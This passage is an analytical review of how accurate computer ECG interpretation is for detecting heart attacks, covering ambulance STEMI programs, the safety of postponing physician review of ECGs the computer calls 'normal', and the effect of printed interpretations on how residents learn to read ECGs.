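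The case for keeping the STEMI criteria is largely practical. Anyone can apply a threshold in millimetres, but recognising a subtle occlusion takes expert judgement, and the experts in De Bie's study disagreed widely about which doubtful tracings were urgent. Lai and colleagues expect that a physician reading a slight ST elevation remotely would also be uncertain, and they advise against adjusting the program to catch such tracings because this could add false alarms. However, they want the program to recognise STEMI equivalents, and they call for research on the signs of OMI.

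In Meyers's study, patients with an occlusion who did not meet the STEMI criteria waited significantly longer for catheterization than those who did, yet had similar rates of adverse outcomes. Supporters of OMI take this to mean that the two groups are equally ill and need equally fast treatment. A sceptic could answer that the longer wait may have done little harm. But if the patients who waited longer had smaller infarctions to begin with, perhaps they would have done better than the others with prompt treatment. The comparison can't separate these possibilities, because the two groups differed in their ECGs as well as in their waiting times. A trial that randomly assigned such patients to immediate or ordinary catheterization would be a better test.

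### How accurate ambulance programs are

*Prehospital electrocardiographic computer identification of ST-segment elevation myocardial infarction* (2013) tested a program on 200 ambulance ECGs from Akron, Ohio. Half came from patients whose STEMI had led the emergency department to activate the catheter laboratory, and half from randomly chosen controls. The program identified 58 of the 100 STEMIs and raised no false alarms.

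The program raised no false alarms among the 100 controls, but the sample was small, and the 95% confidence interval for specificity runs from 96% to 100%. That difference matters because most ambulance patients do not have a STEMI. If crews record 1,000 ECGs, 50 of which show a STEMI, a program with 58% sensitivity finds 29 and misses 21. At 96% specificity, it also raises 38 false alarms among the other 950 patients, so only 29 of its 67 positive statements are right, a positive predictive value of 43%. At 100% specificity, all of its positive statements are right.

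The Hong Kong program, by contrast, missed few STEMIs but raised many false alarms. Lai and colleagues studied 2,210 ambulance ECGs from patients with chest pain in late 2021. Two physicians read each tracing without seeing the program's result, and a third settled their disagreements. The program detected 106 of 112 STEMIs (94.6%) but raised the 255 false alarms, for a specificity of 87.9% and a positive predictive value of 29.4%.

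Part of the gap in sensitivity comes from how the studies scored the programs. The Akron investigators counted every output other than "acute MI suspected" as a miss, even when the program reported that the tracing was too poor to interpret. Lai and colleagues left out 103 tracings that the program could not interpret and another 124 that their readers could not. Sensitivity in Hong Kong dropped to 81.0% when they used the discharge diagnosis as the reference, mainly because some infarctions appeared on the ECG only after the ambulance ride.

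The choice of program matters too. According to Lai and colleagues, an earlier pilot study in Hong Kong used a different monitor and software, which had a sensitivity of 53.8% and a specificity of 99.6% against emergency physicians' diagnoses. The program Lai and colleagues tested had a sensitivity of 80.0% and a specificity of 85.9% against the same kind of reference. It may not be a typical rule-based program, since they call it rule-based in their title but statistics-based in their discussion.

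Alrawashdeh, Ihtoub and colleagues (2025), in *Prehospital ECG Interpretation Methods for ST-Elevation MI Detection and Catheterization Laboratory Activation*, pooled eight studies of computer interpretation. Sensitivity was 73% (95% confidence interval 58% to 84%) and specificity 97% (93% to 98%). An earlier meta-analysis that Lai and colleagues cite had put sensitivity at 85.4%. The studies differ so much that neither average describes any particular program, but the pooled figures allow a comparison. The table applies each result to the same 1,000 ECGs with 50 STEMIs:

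| Sensitivity and specificity | STEMIs found | STEMIs missed | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akron, as measured (58%, 100%) | 29 | 21 | 0 | 100% |
| Akron, lower bound for specificity (58%, 96%) | 29 | 21 | 38 | 43% |
| Alrawashdeh and colleagues, pooled (73%, 97%) | 37 | 13 | 29 | 56% |
| Lai and colleagues, blinded readers (94.6%, 87.9%) | 47 | 3 | 115 | 29% |

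The Hong Kong program would detect 18 more STEMIs than the Akron program but raise 77 to 115 more false alarms. Whether the switch is worthwhile depends on how easily someone can stop a false alarm before the patient reaches the catheter laboratory.

Specificity also depends on who gets an ECG. In a much larger study that Lai and colleagues cite, crews recorded ECGs for many symptoms besides chest pain, and specificity reached 98.7%. Since only 1.4% of the patients had a STEMI, about half of the program's STEMI diagnoses would still have been wrong. *Diagnostic performance of a new ECG algorithm for reducing false positive cases* included only patients whom crews had already sent directly to the catheter laboratory. Lai and colleagues report that a setting designed for high specificity reached only 51.5% in that study. Its patients without a STEMI were the hardest to rule out because they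 had already looked suspicious enough to send.

### From the statement to the catheter laboratory

Coffey and colleagues describe a system in San Diego in which paramedics relied on the program to identify a STEMI. If it reported one, they transmitted the ECG and alerted the hospital by radio. A nurse took the tracing to a physician, who decided whether to activate the laboratory. The physician therefore had a chance to catch a false alarm before activation. But a missed STEMI did not trigger the transmission, so a physician might not have seen the tracing until the patient arrived.

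Rotterdam's protocol gives the statement more direct influence. If the software reports a STEMI, the crew drives straight to a hospital that performs angioplasty, alerts it, and transmits the ECG for the medical file. Tracings that don't meet the criteria but have a total ST deviation of at least 0.8 mV go to a cardiologist or cardiology resident for an immediate reading. If the software reports a rhythm or conduction disorder, the crew normally takes the patient to a hospital that doesn't perform angioplasty, unless they strongly suspect an infarction. A patient like McLaren's, whose bundle branch block hid a blocked artery, would therefore normally go straight to an angioplasty hospital only if the crew strongly suspected an infarction.

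Hong Kong's ambulance crews learn to record ECGs but not to interpret them. They send every ECG to an emergency physician, and also telephone if the program labels it as STEMI. The physician therefore has a chance to catch STEMIs the program missed as well as its false alarms. To avoid unnecessary activations, Lai and colleagues suggest having a physician remotely read the ECGs that the program labels as STEMI. If physicians read only those, they would stop many false alarms but would not catch any STEMIs the program missed.

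Alrawashdeh and colleagues found that hospitals cancelled 22.3% of activations as inconsistent with STEMI when a computer interpreted the ECG, and 13.2% when a specialist read a transmitted ECG. The difference could be due to chance, since the interval for the computer figure is 7.4% to 37.3%. The angiogram showed no artery responsible for the symptoms in a further 13.2% of activations based on computer interpretation and 11.0% of those based on a specialist's reading.

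The same review found that ambulance clinicians detected 94% of STEMIs, more than either the computer or the remote specialists. However, in seven of the review's studies, the human readers had been shown the computer's diagnosis, which may explain some of their correct readings or errors. The result therefore doesn't establish that crews should ignore the software.

Physicians can reject many false alarms, as they did in Hong Kong. The program reported a STEMI in 402 patients for whom an emergency physician's diagnosis was available, but the physicians diagnosed a STEMI in only 92 of them, overruling the other 310 statements (77%). By contrast, the residents in Southern and Arnsten's experiment chose urgent revascularization three times as often when a false "ACUTE MI" was on the page. The Hong Kong physicians could examine real patients, and they may also have learned to expect false alarms,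 because about three-quarters of the program's positive statements were wrong.

### Patients whom the hospital declined

Iftikhar, Bond and colleagues (2021) compared computer and nurse interpretations of ECGs in *Human–Computer Agreement of Electrocardiogram Interpretation for Patients Referred to and Declined*. At Altnagelvin Hospital in Northern Ireland, paramedics who suspect an infarction telephone a specialist "activator nurse" and describe the symptoms and the ECG. The study included all 1,464 patients whom the hospital declined for primary angioplasty from 2015 to 2017. Three physicians classified each computer and nurse interpretation by whether it suggested an acute infarction.

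| | Computer: infarction | Computer: no infarction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse: infarction | 342 | 292 | 634 |
| Nurse: no infarction | 380 | 450 | 830 |
| Total | 722 | 742 | 1,464 |

(The paper's discussion at one point attributes the 380 to the nurses, but the totals fit only the arrangement shown here.)

They agreed on 792 patients, or 54.1%. Two readers who each suggested an infarction about as often as these did, but at random, would agree on 50.1%. Cohen's kappa measures how far the actual agreement $p_o$ exceeds this chance level $p_e$:

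$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.541 - 0.501}{1 - 0.501} \approx 0.08.$$

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, so 0.08 is barely better than chance. The nurses may therefore have paid little attention to the software. They suggested an infarction in 47% of the patients for whom the software had suggested one and in 39% of the others.

However, the study excluded every patient the hospital accepted. The hospital probably accepted patients when the nurse and the computer both identified a clear STEMI, so the data omit those agreements. The data also omit any patient accepted because a nurse followed a false computer statement. Agreement among all referred patients was therefore probably higher, and the low kappa does not establish that nurses resist wrong statements.

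The study also cannot show how many infarctions the software or the nurses missed. According to the paper, none of the 1,464 patients had an acute STEMI, and the hospital was right to decline all of them. The computer's 722 suggestions of infarction look like false alarms by that standard, but the category was broad. It included "inferior infarct" in the computer's interpretations and ST depression in the nurses', and either can appear in a patient who is seriously ill without a STEMI.

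The nurses' readings varied more with the time of day than the software's did. The nurses suggested an infarction in 53% of patients between midnight and 6 a.m. and in 41% during the day, while the computer's rates were 47% and 50%. Iftikhar and colleagues speculate that nurses are more cautious at night because fewer colleagues are available for a second opinion. If so, a computer statement might also influence them most at night, but the study didn't test that.

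### From a missed infarction to a harmed patient

There is strong evidence that the software misses infarctions. Several programs missed a fifth or more of STEMIs in at least one comparison, and counting occlusions that don't meet the STEMI criteria would raise the number. Critics often fail to separate this claim from two others, that physicians accept those misses and that patients suffer as a result.

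There is much less evidence on how often physicians accept the program's misses. In Hong Kong, emergency physicians diagnosed 115 STEMIs, including 23 that the ambulance program had not reported. A slightly different set of records shows 116 at discharge. The similar totals suggest that few STEMIs left the emergency department unrecognised, though the paper doesn't compare the two diagnoses patient by patient, and the figures exclude occlusions that never met STEMI criteria.

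In the study of emergency activations that McLaren cites, the software had not labelled 44.6% of the first ECGs as STEMI. Physicians eventually activated the laboratory for all of these patients, but they took longer after an unlabelled ECG. The missing label may have slowed them, or the tracings may have been more subtle. Because the study included only activations, it leaves out the most relevant patients, those for whom a physician accepted the miss and never activated the laboratory.

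In one of McLaren's own cases, the computer attributed a 50-year-old's ST elevation to early repolarisation, but someone recognised the infarction and activated the catheterisation laboratory, where an angiogram showed a completely blocked artery. In another, the computer called a 50-year-old's ECG normal. The staff missed the signs of a blocked artery and didn't open it until 22 hours after the patient arrived, by which time the heart had lost some pumping strength. The signs were subtle, so the staff might have missed them even without the computer's interpretation.

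The claim that patients are harmed has the weakest support, because the best figures concern missed infarctions in general. EMOttawa, an emergency medicine blog, summarises a 2008 study of patients from 51 Canadian hospitals. When a central laboratory found ST elevation that the local hospital had not recognised, the patient was less likely to receive aspirin, heparin or treatment to reopen the artery. The odds of dying within a year were 2.21 times as high, after adjustment for other risk factors. Failing to recognise a STEMI therefore probably endangers the patient, but the summary doesn't include the computer's interpretations of those ECGs.

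Iftikhar and colleagues found no clear link between the computer's interpretation and death within a year. The odds of dying were 1.30 times as high when the computer had suggested an infarction, with a 95% interval from 0.78 to 2.17. None of these patients had a STEMI, so the result doesn't show what happens when the software misses one.

The size of the harm therefore depends on how often physicians accept the software's misses, which none of these studies measured. In the worked example, the software misses 21 STEMIs. Physicians would overlook about 2 of them if they accepted a tenth of the misses, and about 10 if they accepted half. They would have missed some of these even without the software's statement. To find out how many, researchers would have to repeat Southern and Arnsten's experiment with subtle infarctions and a false "not STEMI" statement, and record how quickly physicians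 activated the catheterization laboratory.

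## Postponing physician review when the computer says normal

Emergency departments usually record ECGs at triage, where staff decide which patients need a physician first. A nurse or technician records one from anyone with chest pain or similar symptoms and takes it to a physician, who often has to turn away from another patient to check it for a STEMI. At the Massachusetts hospital that Deutsch and colleagues studied, the computer labels about 40% of these ECGs "normal" or "otherwise normal" (a slow pulse with nothing else wrong, for example). Some emergency physicians propose waiting to read these ECGs until they see the patient, so that nobody has to interrupt them.

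Postponing review differs from accepting a wrong computer statement after looking at the tracing. A physician who looks at the tracing and agrees that it is normal has had a chance to notice a raised ST segment. If she postpones her review, the statement at first affects only when she looks, but if it is wrong, a patient with a blocked artery may be left in the waiting room. She can still accept the error later, when she reads the tracing with "normal" printed on it.

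Current guidance doesn't provide for postponing physician review. As Deutsch and colleagues describe it, the American Heart Association's 10-minute rule covers all emergency patients with chest pain. *The utility of the triage electrocardiogram* (Noll, Alvey and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar European target of under 10 minutes for recording and interpreting the ECG.

Stanley, Sonksen and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of machine electrocardiogram interpretation and implementation of a de-prioritization protocol*, report that some British centres have nevertheless stopped requiring a clinician to read an ECG with a normal computer interpretation. This goes further than postponing the review. The two proposals are easy to confuse because an influential American study concluded that "eliminating physician review" might be safe, while REBEL EM's commentary on it, *Triage ECGs*, took the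 result to support only a delay.

The case for postponing physician review depends on the claims that interruptions harm the physician's other work, that a computer reading of "normal" almost rules out an ECG needing immediate action, and that a later reading catches the remaining cases soon enough.

### What an interruption costs

Emergency physicians are interrupted 5 to 15 times an hour, according to Soares, Price and colleagues in *Accuracy Screening for ST Elevation Myocardial Infarction in a Task-switching Simulation*. They cite observational studies that link interruptions to errors, but also experiments on surgery, clinical decisions and drug ordering that found no such link. Busy periods could explain the difference, since they bring more interruptions and more mistakes.

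In one experiment, 35 emergency physicians watched videos of a medical student presenting complicated patients. Every minute the video paused, and the physician had 15 seconds to judge an ECG, a chest X-ray or a laboratory result from an unknown patient in triage. Afterwards the physicians watched other videos without interruptions, then judged a second set of tests with no time limit. Each set included 13 ECGs, five of which showed a STEMI.

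Accuracy was 89% with interruptions and 91% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21). The physicians detected about the same share of STEMIs either way (82% and 81%). When they had little confidence in a reading, however, they were less accurate if it had interrupted them. Everyone did the interrupted session first, so practice may have improved the later results and exaggerated any harm from interruption.

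The experiment provides little evidence about the main complaint, that the ECG distracts the physician from the patient she is already treating. Soares and colleagues tested how well participants remembered the patients in the videos, but they used the scores to predict accuracy on the ECGs and didn't report whether interruptions had lowered the scores. The video also stopped during each interruption, whereas a real patient may keep talking or deteriorating.

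Postponement would also remove only a small share of all interruptions. Ioannides, Brownstein and colleagues, in *Quantifying Emergency Physician Interruptions due to Electrocardiogram Review*, observed 20 shifts totalling 150 hours and counted 211 ECG reviews. Three quarters of the reviews took less than 30 seconds, and 102 interrupted another task. If 40% of those interruptions concerned "normal" or "otherwise normal" tracings, postponing them would spare a physician about two interruptions in an eight-hour shift, out of the 40 to 120 estimated from Soares's figures. Holmes, Winters and Bing (2022), who favour postponement, cite a figure of 74% for triage ECGs that interrupt another task in *In response to “Emergency physicians should interpret every triage ECG”*, which would raise the saving to about three.

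Stanley and colleagues report a much larger benefit. At their English hospital, the average time between a patient's ECG and arrival at a same-day care unit fell from 9.9 to 3.4 hours after the new rule took effect. But skipping a reading that usually takes under half a minute can hardly explain a reduction of six and a half hours, even if the tracing sometimes waits for a free physician. They compared two five-day periods with no control group, and they warn that a new computer system had made the recorded times less reliable.

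### How often "normal" hides an emergency

*Safety of Computer Interpretation of Normal Triage Electrocardiograms* (Hughes, Lewis and colleagues, 2017) covers 855 triage ECGs collected over 16 weeks at the University of North Carolina. GE's Marquette 12SL program called 222 of them normal. A cardiologist's final reading differed on 13 of those, and two emergency physicians judged whether the cardiologist's reading would have changed the patient's care at triage. One physician said one patient should have had a bed immediately. The abstract gives a negative predictive value (the share of "normal" statements that are right) of 99%, though counting only that patient as an error gives 221 of 222, or about 99.5%.

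Three larger studies followed. In *Emergent cardiac outcomes in patients with normal electrocardiograms in the emergency department* (2022), Winters and colleagues searched hospital records for patients who needed urgent catheterization. Deutsch and colleagues included "otherwise normal" statements as well as "normal" ones. In *Safety and accuracy of the computer interpretation of normal ECGs at triage* (2024), Langlois-Carbonneau, Dufresne and colleagues recorded whether the emergency physician's immediate reading agreed with the program and whether care changed. The last two studies tested Marquette 12SL.

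| Study | "Normal" ECGs | What counted as a miss | Misses | Upper 95% limit for the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues | 222 | Cardiologist disagreed, and an emergency physician would have changed triage | 1 | 2.5% |
| Winters and colleagues | 989 | Catheterization within four hours | 0 | 0.3% |
| Deutsch and colleagues | 2,275 | Cardiologist read a STEMI | 0 | 0.4% |
| Langlois-Carbonneau and colleagues | 1,051 | Relevant change in emergency care | 3 | 0.8% |

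A study that finds no misses doesn't show that misses never happen. If the true miss rate is $p$ and the ECGs are independent, the chance of seeing none among $n$ "normal" ECGs is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that still leaves a 5% chance of seeing none is given by

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

With no misses among 300 ECGs read as normal, the true miss rate could still be about 1%. If one "normal" reading in 100 missed an emergency, a run of 300 without a miss would occur about 5% of the time. Statisticians call this estimate the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

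The rule gives a limit of 0.3% for Winters's 989 ECGs, the same as the published limit, and 0.13% for Deutsch's 2,275, lower than the limit in the paper. Even 0.13% would matter nationally. Deutsch and colleagues put emergency visits for chest pain in the United States at more than nine million a year. If 40% of those patients had a "normal" or "otherwise normal" ECG, a miss rate of 0.13% would mean about 4,700 missed emergencies a year.

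Smith, who wants physicians to see every triage ECG, objected that 222 normal tracings were too few. In his blog post *Just a few cases that the computer called “normal”*, he quotes the interval for Hughes's result as 97% to 100% and asks whether readers would like to be only 97% sure of not missing an emergency. The objection was fair in 2017, but 97% was the bottom of the range, not the best estimate, and the later studies have narrowed the range considerably.

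A high negative predictive value is also weak evidence that the software is useful, because few people with a triage ECG have a blocked artery. If 2% do, a machine that printed "normal" on 40% of tracings at random would still be right on 98% of those tracings. To judge what the software adds, readers also need to know how many infarctions the department saw and what share of them the software called normal.

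Two smaller studies produced much worse figures. In *Can an ECG performed during emergency department triage and interpreted as normal*, Tabner, Jones and colleagues (2021) randomly selected 40 "normal" ECGs from patients without chest pain at a hospital in Derby, England. Two emergency physicians read them without seeing the computer statement or any patient details. At least one wanted to change the triage plan for 48% of the patients, which gives a negative predictive value of about 53%. Both wanted a change for only 13%, and the changes included "review old ECGs". The study didn't follow the patients to find out whether any of the changes were necessary, so it mainly shows how cautious physicians are with an isolated tracing. Tabner and colleagues concluded that immediate review should continue.

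Stanley and colleagues tested a different program, in the Mindray R12 machine, by having two cardiologists read ECGs without seeing its statements. Of the 153 ECGs the program called normal, both cardiologists agreed on 106 (69%), one agreed on 38, and neither agreed on nine. Stanley and colleagues counted a statement as right if either cardiologist agreed with it, which gave a negative predictive value of 94.1%. They report that none of the 38 ECGs on which the cardiologists differed needed immediate review, but they don't describe what the other nine showed. Even if all nine were harmless, results for Marquette 12SL may not hold for another manufacturer's program, because De Bie and colleagues found that programs differ in which tracings they call normal.

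### A cardiologist's reading or a blocked artery

Most of these studies used the cardiologist's final report as the reference reading, which can conceal misses because the cardiologist may have seen the word "normal" and accepted it. Deutsch's cardiologists were blinded to the study, but they filed their reports through the usual procedure, and the paper doesn't mention anyone hiding the computer statement from them. In Hughes's study, the emergency physicians saw only the 13 tracings that the cardiologist had changed, so any error the cardiologist had accepted counted as a correct "normal".

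A cardiologist who reads an ECG independently may also miss a blocked artery. McLaren's *Four patients with chest pain and 'normal' ECG* describes a patient whose first two ECGs were normal according to both Marquette 12SL and the final cardiology report. An angiogram then showed that the main artery at the front of the heart was completely blocked. By that evidence the software missed an infarction twice, but comparing its readings with the cardiologist's would show no error.

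One of the three patients whose care changed in Langlois-Carbonneau's study shows the same problem. In *Chest pain and computer 'normal' ECG. Wait for troponin?*, McLaren quotes the paper's account of this patient, a 68-year-old woman with a final diagnosis of STEMI. The emergency physician had noted a slight ST elevation, but a blinded cardiologist called the same tracing normal. McLaren argues that the patient's outcome should be the standard. That is reasonable because the purpose of the reading is to find patients who need treatment, but an angiogram can't show what was visible on the ECG. If an artery is blocked and the tracing really is normal, a physician's immediate reading won't help.

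Urgent treatment is also an unreliable measure of outcome, because it happens only if someone recognises the emergency. McLaren's patient who waited 22 hours for catheterization after a "normal" ECG would not have counted as a miss in Winters's study, because the procedure came after the first four hours. Two of Winters's patients had later procedures. The podcast Emergency Medical Minute reports that one received three stents in an old bypass graft and the other had bypass surgery. Neither procedure was necessarily for an emergency that the first ECG could have revealed.

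Deutsch's best evidence for safety is therefore the discharge diagnosis, which doesn't depend on the cardiologist's reading of the ECG. None of the 2,275 patients had a final diagnosis of STEMI or any other acute coronary syndrome, and only 32 were admitted to hospital. But the investigators didn't follow patients after the visit, and nine had left before anyone saw them. The paper also acknowledges that it tested for STEMI and not for occlusion myocardial infarction (OMI) with too little ST elevation to qualify as STEMI.

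That limitation now matters more. According to *Artificial Intelligence Detection of Occlusive Myocardial Infarction from Electrocardiograms Interpreted as “Normal”* (2025), the American College of Cardiology's 2022 advice on chest pain lists several other ECG patterns that call for emergency angiography. They include unusually broad, tall T waves and signs of a blocked artery at the back of the heart.

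### Infarctions with a "normal" first ECG

Other researchers have started with infarctions and looked back at the first ECG. The main study of this kind, by McLaren, Meyers, Smith and Chartier, appeared in *Academic Emergency Medicine* in 2024. It covered seven years of emergency catheter laboratory activations, at two urban teaching hospitals according to Relias Media's *Computer Interpreted ECGs Sometimes Miss Acute Coronary Occlusion*. McLaren reports that the computer had labelled the first ECG normal or otherwise normal in 16 (4.1%) of the 394 patients with an artery that had caused the infarction.

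Emergency physicians recognised six of the 16 infarctions from the start. These patients reached the catheter laboratory an average of 80 minutes after arrival, compared with 238 minutes for the other ten. Quick recognition probably explains much of that gap, but the six may also have had clearer signs or worse symptoms. The 4.1% figure is probably too low for all blocked arteries, because the study left out patients for whom nobody activated the laboratory.

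A miss rate of 4% is compatible with a negative predictive value above 99%. The miss rate is the share of infarctions that the software calls normal, and the negative predictive value is the share of "normal" statements that are right. Suppose that 10,000 people have a triage ECG, 200 of them have a blocked artery, and the software prints "normal" or "otherwise normal" for 4,000. If it does so for 4.1% of the 200, about 8 of the 4,000 have a blocked artery, so the statement is right 99.8% of the time.

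At that rate, Langlois-Carbonneau's patients would have had about two blocked arteries, and two patients did go urgently to the catheter laboratory. Deutsch's patients would have had four or five, but the study found none. Chance alone is unlikely to explain that difference. Deutsch's patients may have had fewer blocked arteries than the example assumes, since their median age was 47, or the hospital may have missed some.

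In the 2025 paper on artificial intelligence, conventional software labeled the first ECG normal in 37 of the 42 patients with proven OMI (88%). The 88% is not a miss rate, because the investigators chose cases with at least one ECG labeled normal, and most came from Smith's blog. Smith and two of his co-authors also own shares in the company whose software they tested as an alternative. The series does show that such misses occur, and four tracings that the conventional software labeled normal even met the criteria for STEMI.

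### Whether a later reading is soon enough

Deutsch and colleagues suggest that ECGs the computer calls "normal" can wait until the physician evaluates the patient, which may take a few minutes in a quiet department or hours in a crowded one. Their study can't show the effect of that wait, because a physician still saw every ECG immediately. Neither can Langlois-Carbonneau's, in which physicians read the tracings in real time. Both studies tested the accuracy of the "normal" reading without testing a department that relied on it.

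Hospitals routinely measure troponin, a protein released by damaged heart muscle, in patients with chest pain. The test might catch an infarction while the ECG awaits review, but it can miss an early one because troponin takes time to rise. In the post about waiting for troponin, McLaren describes a 50-year-old who had been in pain for an hour and whose ECG the computer called normal. The first troponin was 6 ng/L, well below the limit of 26. The emergency physician saw the ECG immediately, recognised a blocked artery and activated the catheter laboratory. A later troponin was 4,000 ng/L. If the physician's review had been postponed, the first troponin result would have seemed to confirm that nothing was wrong.

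Immediate review would have made less difference to the 68-year-old woman in Langlois-Carbonneau's study, whom the software missed. The physician noted her ST elevation but activated the catheterization laboratory only when her troponin came back positive, so it is unclear whether a prompt reading helped her.

A physician at triage can also compare the tracing with an older one. McLaren's 2022 teaching page shows the ECG of a 60-year-old who had had chest pain on exertion for two weeks but had none on arrival. The software labeled the ECG normal. Staff at triage saw that the T waves had changed since an earlier ECG, which suggested that a blocked artery had recently reopened. Such an artery can block again while the patient waits. An angiogram three days later showed a 95% narrowing.

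Some patients leave before a postponed review takes place. If review had been postponed for the nine people who left Deutsch's department, no emergency physician would have read their ECGs. A cardiologist might have found an error the next day, but someone would then have had to find the patient.

An ECG can also show emergencies other than infarction. Six of Winters's patients had dangerously high blood potassium, which can disturb the heart's rhythm, and one of them had a potentially important change on an ECG that the computer had labeled normal.

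### The case for seeing every ECG and the reply

Litell, Meyers and Smith argued in a 2019 article that a physician should look at every triage ECG, whatever the computer's interpretation. The main reason, which Smith has explained on his blog, is that the software sometimes prints "normal" when it misses a subtle infarction. Usually it prints a vague abnormality instead, and the tracing still goes to a physician, but under a postponement rule nothing prompts anyone to look at a tracing labeled "normal".

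Defenders of this position add that the review takes very little time. Grauer, commenting on McLaren's four cases, says he needed less than five seconds per tracing to see that the patient required an urgent angiogram. But he was reading examples in an article about infarctions that computers had called normal, so he had good reason to expect one. A physician at triage sees hundreds of harmless tracings for each dangerous one. Physicians in Soares's simulation missed almost a fifth of the STEMIs even without interruptions, and those in McLaren's study recognised only six of 16 infarctions at first.

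Supporters of postponement use this to argue that an immediate reading often changes nothing. Winters and colleagues conclude that an immediate reading would not have changed their patients' care. Holmes and colleagues, replying to Smith and his co-authors, say that interruptions cause many medical errors and that large cohorts are better evidence than individual cases. They concede that the evidence is limited. Their point about individual cases is sound, since a collection of misses can't show how common misses are. But it doesn't apply to McLaren's seven-year study, which counted misses among all the activations.

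Both sides' figures can be combined in the example of 10,000 patients. Physicians would read 4,000 "normal" tracings, including 8 from patients with infarctions, and would recognise about 3 of the 8 if they did as well as McLaren's physicians. At 30 seconds each, the readings would take 33 hours, or 11 hours for each infarction recognised. By Ioannides's count, about 1,900 of the readings would interrupt another task.

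Physicians would therefore be interrupted roughly 640 times for each infarction they recognised early. Postponement would do more good than harm only if more than one interruption in 640 led to an error as serious as leaving an artery blocked for an extra two or three hours. None of these studies measured that rate. Better training would weaken the case for postponement, because physicians who recognised all 8 infarctions would be interrupted only about 240 times for each.

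## Learning to read ECGs with the answer already printed

Better training could help physicians catch more of the software's errors, but many residents now learn on tracings that already have a computer's diagnosis printed on them. The diagnosis can help a resident read that tracing, but it may also change how much she learns, which becomes clear only when she has to read without it. Physicians who already read well might lose some of their skill after years of reading with the computer's diagnosis.

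Better scores while the computer's statement is visible don't show whether readers are learning or losing skill. Kashou and colleagues reported gains of 19.9 percentage points for medical students and 14.4 for residents, but these were measured with the statements visible. Suppose a resident reads 56% of tracings correctly alone and 70% with statements. After a year of working with statements, she might read 50%, 56% or 65% correctly alone. Her score with statements could stay at 70% even if her own skill had fallen, because she might be copying them more often.

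### How well physicians read alone

*Accuracy of Physicians' Electrocardiogram Interpretations* (Cook, Oh and Pusic, 2020), a meta-analysis of 78 studies, is the largest summary of how accurately physicians read ECGs unaided. NEJM Journal Watch gives the pooled accuracy as 42% for medical students, 56% for residents, 69% for practising physicians and 75% for cardiologists and cardiology fellows. Training improved accuracy, but only to a median of 67%.

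The tests behind these figures were often poor. JournalFeed's *How Accurate Is Your ECG Interpretation?* reports that most investigators wrote their own, typically with about ten questions, and that no standard set of tracings exists. On a ten-question test, a resident with a true accuracy of 56% would score between 3 and 8 about 95% of the time. This chance variation averages out over thousands of participants, but differences in difficulty between tests may not. If investigators gave cardiologists harder tracings than they gave students, the true gap between the two groups is wider than 33 points.

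Results from more recent tests of residents vary just as much. Akalu, Nigatu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of the Accuracy of Electrocardiogram Interpretation in Emergency and Critical Care*, tested 57 emergency residents in Addis Ababa in 2021. The residents averaged 4.4 correct answers out of 15 (29%), and none of those in their first year got more than half right. The paper calls this comparable to results from South Africa and Australia, but the averages it cites are much higher, at 46% in South Africa and 50% to 68% in Australia, depending on seniority.

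Kaye, Khan and colleagues (2023), in *Implementation of a longitudinal, near-peer ECG didactic curriculum in an internal medicine, residency program*, found that residents in Buffalo, New York, read ECGs with 61% accuracy before taking an ECG course. Residents in later years felt significantly more comfortable reading ECGs but were not significantly more accurate. First-year residents averaged 5.05 correct out of 8, and third- and fourth-year residents averaged 5.81 (p = 0.115).

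Cook's figures are some evidence that people can learn from tracings with the answer printed on them. Machines have printed diagnoses for decades, and practising physicians still read ECGs better than students do. But they might have improved faster without the printed diagnoses, and some cardiologists may have been good at ECGs to begin with.

### Less searching, less practice

A resident who sees "left bundle branch block" printed at the top of the sheet has less reason to measure the QRS complex, so she may get less practice. The worry is that after enough tracings read this way, she won't be able to tell when the program is wrong, and her overreading will no longer protect the patient. Patel raises a similar concern about trainees and artificial intelligence in a letter to the journal *Arrhythmia*, but the letter is an opinion, not a trial.

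The last step has the best support. In the Brno experiment, the cardiology fellows were better both at reading ECGs unaided and at telling right computer interpretations from wrong ones. In Tsai's trial, wrong interpretations changed a smaller share of the readings that would otherwise have been correct.

The evidence is mixed on whether printed interpretations make physicians search the ECG less. Physicians read ECGs faster with them, but in Grundgeiger's eye-tracking study, a written diagnosis hardly changed the share of time they spent looking at the relevant segments.

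The least tested step is the claim that less searching means less learning. It is plausible, since *Comparing the effectiveness of asynchronous e-modules and didactic lectures to teach electrocardiogram interpretation* describes ECG reading as a technical skill that takes frequent practice. But *Competency in interpretation of 12-lead electrocardiograms* found no evidence-based minimum number of tracings for gaining or keeping competence. Akalu and colleagues cite recommended figures of 100 for a general internist and 750 for a cardiologist. Under such a count, a resident also gets the same credit for a tracing she worked out herself as for one on which she only agreed with the printout.

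### The statement as feedback

Kashou disagrees, arguing in GE HealthCare's *The ECG* that computer readings give trainees immediate feedback on their own interpretations.

Residents may get little feedback on their ECG readings apart from the printed interpretation. All 57 residents in Addis Ababa told Akalu and colleagues that nothing bad had ever happened because of their readings. Senior colleagues may have caught many of the errors, since 47 of the residents usually asked for help, but some residents may never have been told about them. A printed interpretation at least lets residents see a disagreement while they are still reading the tracing.

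The value of this feedback depends on how often the program is right when the program and the resident disagree. If a resident is right 56% of the time, a program is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, then in 100 readings the program will be right and the resident wrong on about 40, and the reverse on about 6. Both will be wrong on about 4, where they may or may not give the same answer. The program is therefore right in 80% to 88% of their disagreements, so the resident can learn fairly well from it.

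In the New York study, only about 25% of the program's rhythm statements were right for paced rhythms. On these tracings, the program would be right in only 13% to 21% of its disagreements with the same resident. If she treated the statement as the answer, she would learn the program's mistakes. The real figures would differ because residents often misread the same tracings that software does. Still, residents probably learn common, easy patterns from these statements better than they learn the patterns on which physicians most need to catch errors.

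Feedback normally comes after an answer, but the computer's interpretation is usually printed on the ECG before the resident looks at it. If she reads the interpretation first, she has no answer of her own to correct. The interpretation also often names a diagnosis without showing the evidence for it. A resident who has overlooked small P waves learns from "normal sinus rhythm" that she was wrong, but not where the P waves are.

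### Practice with immediate correction

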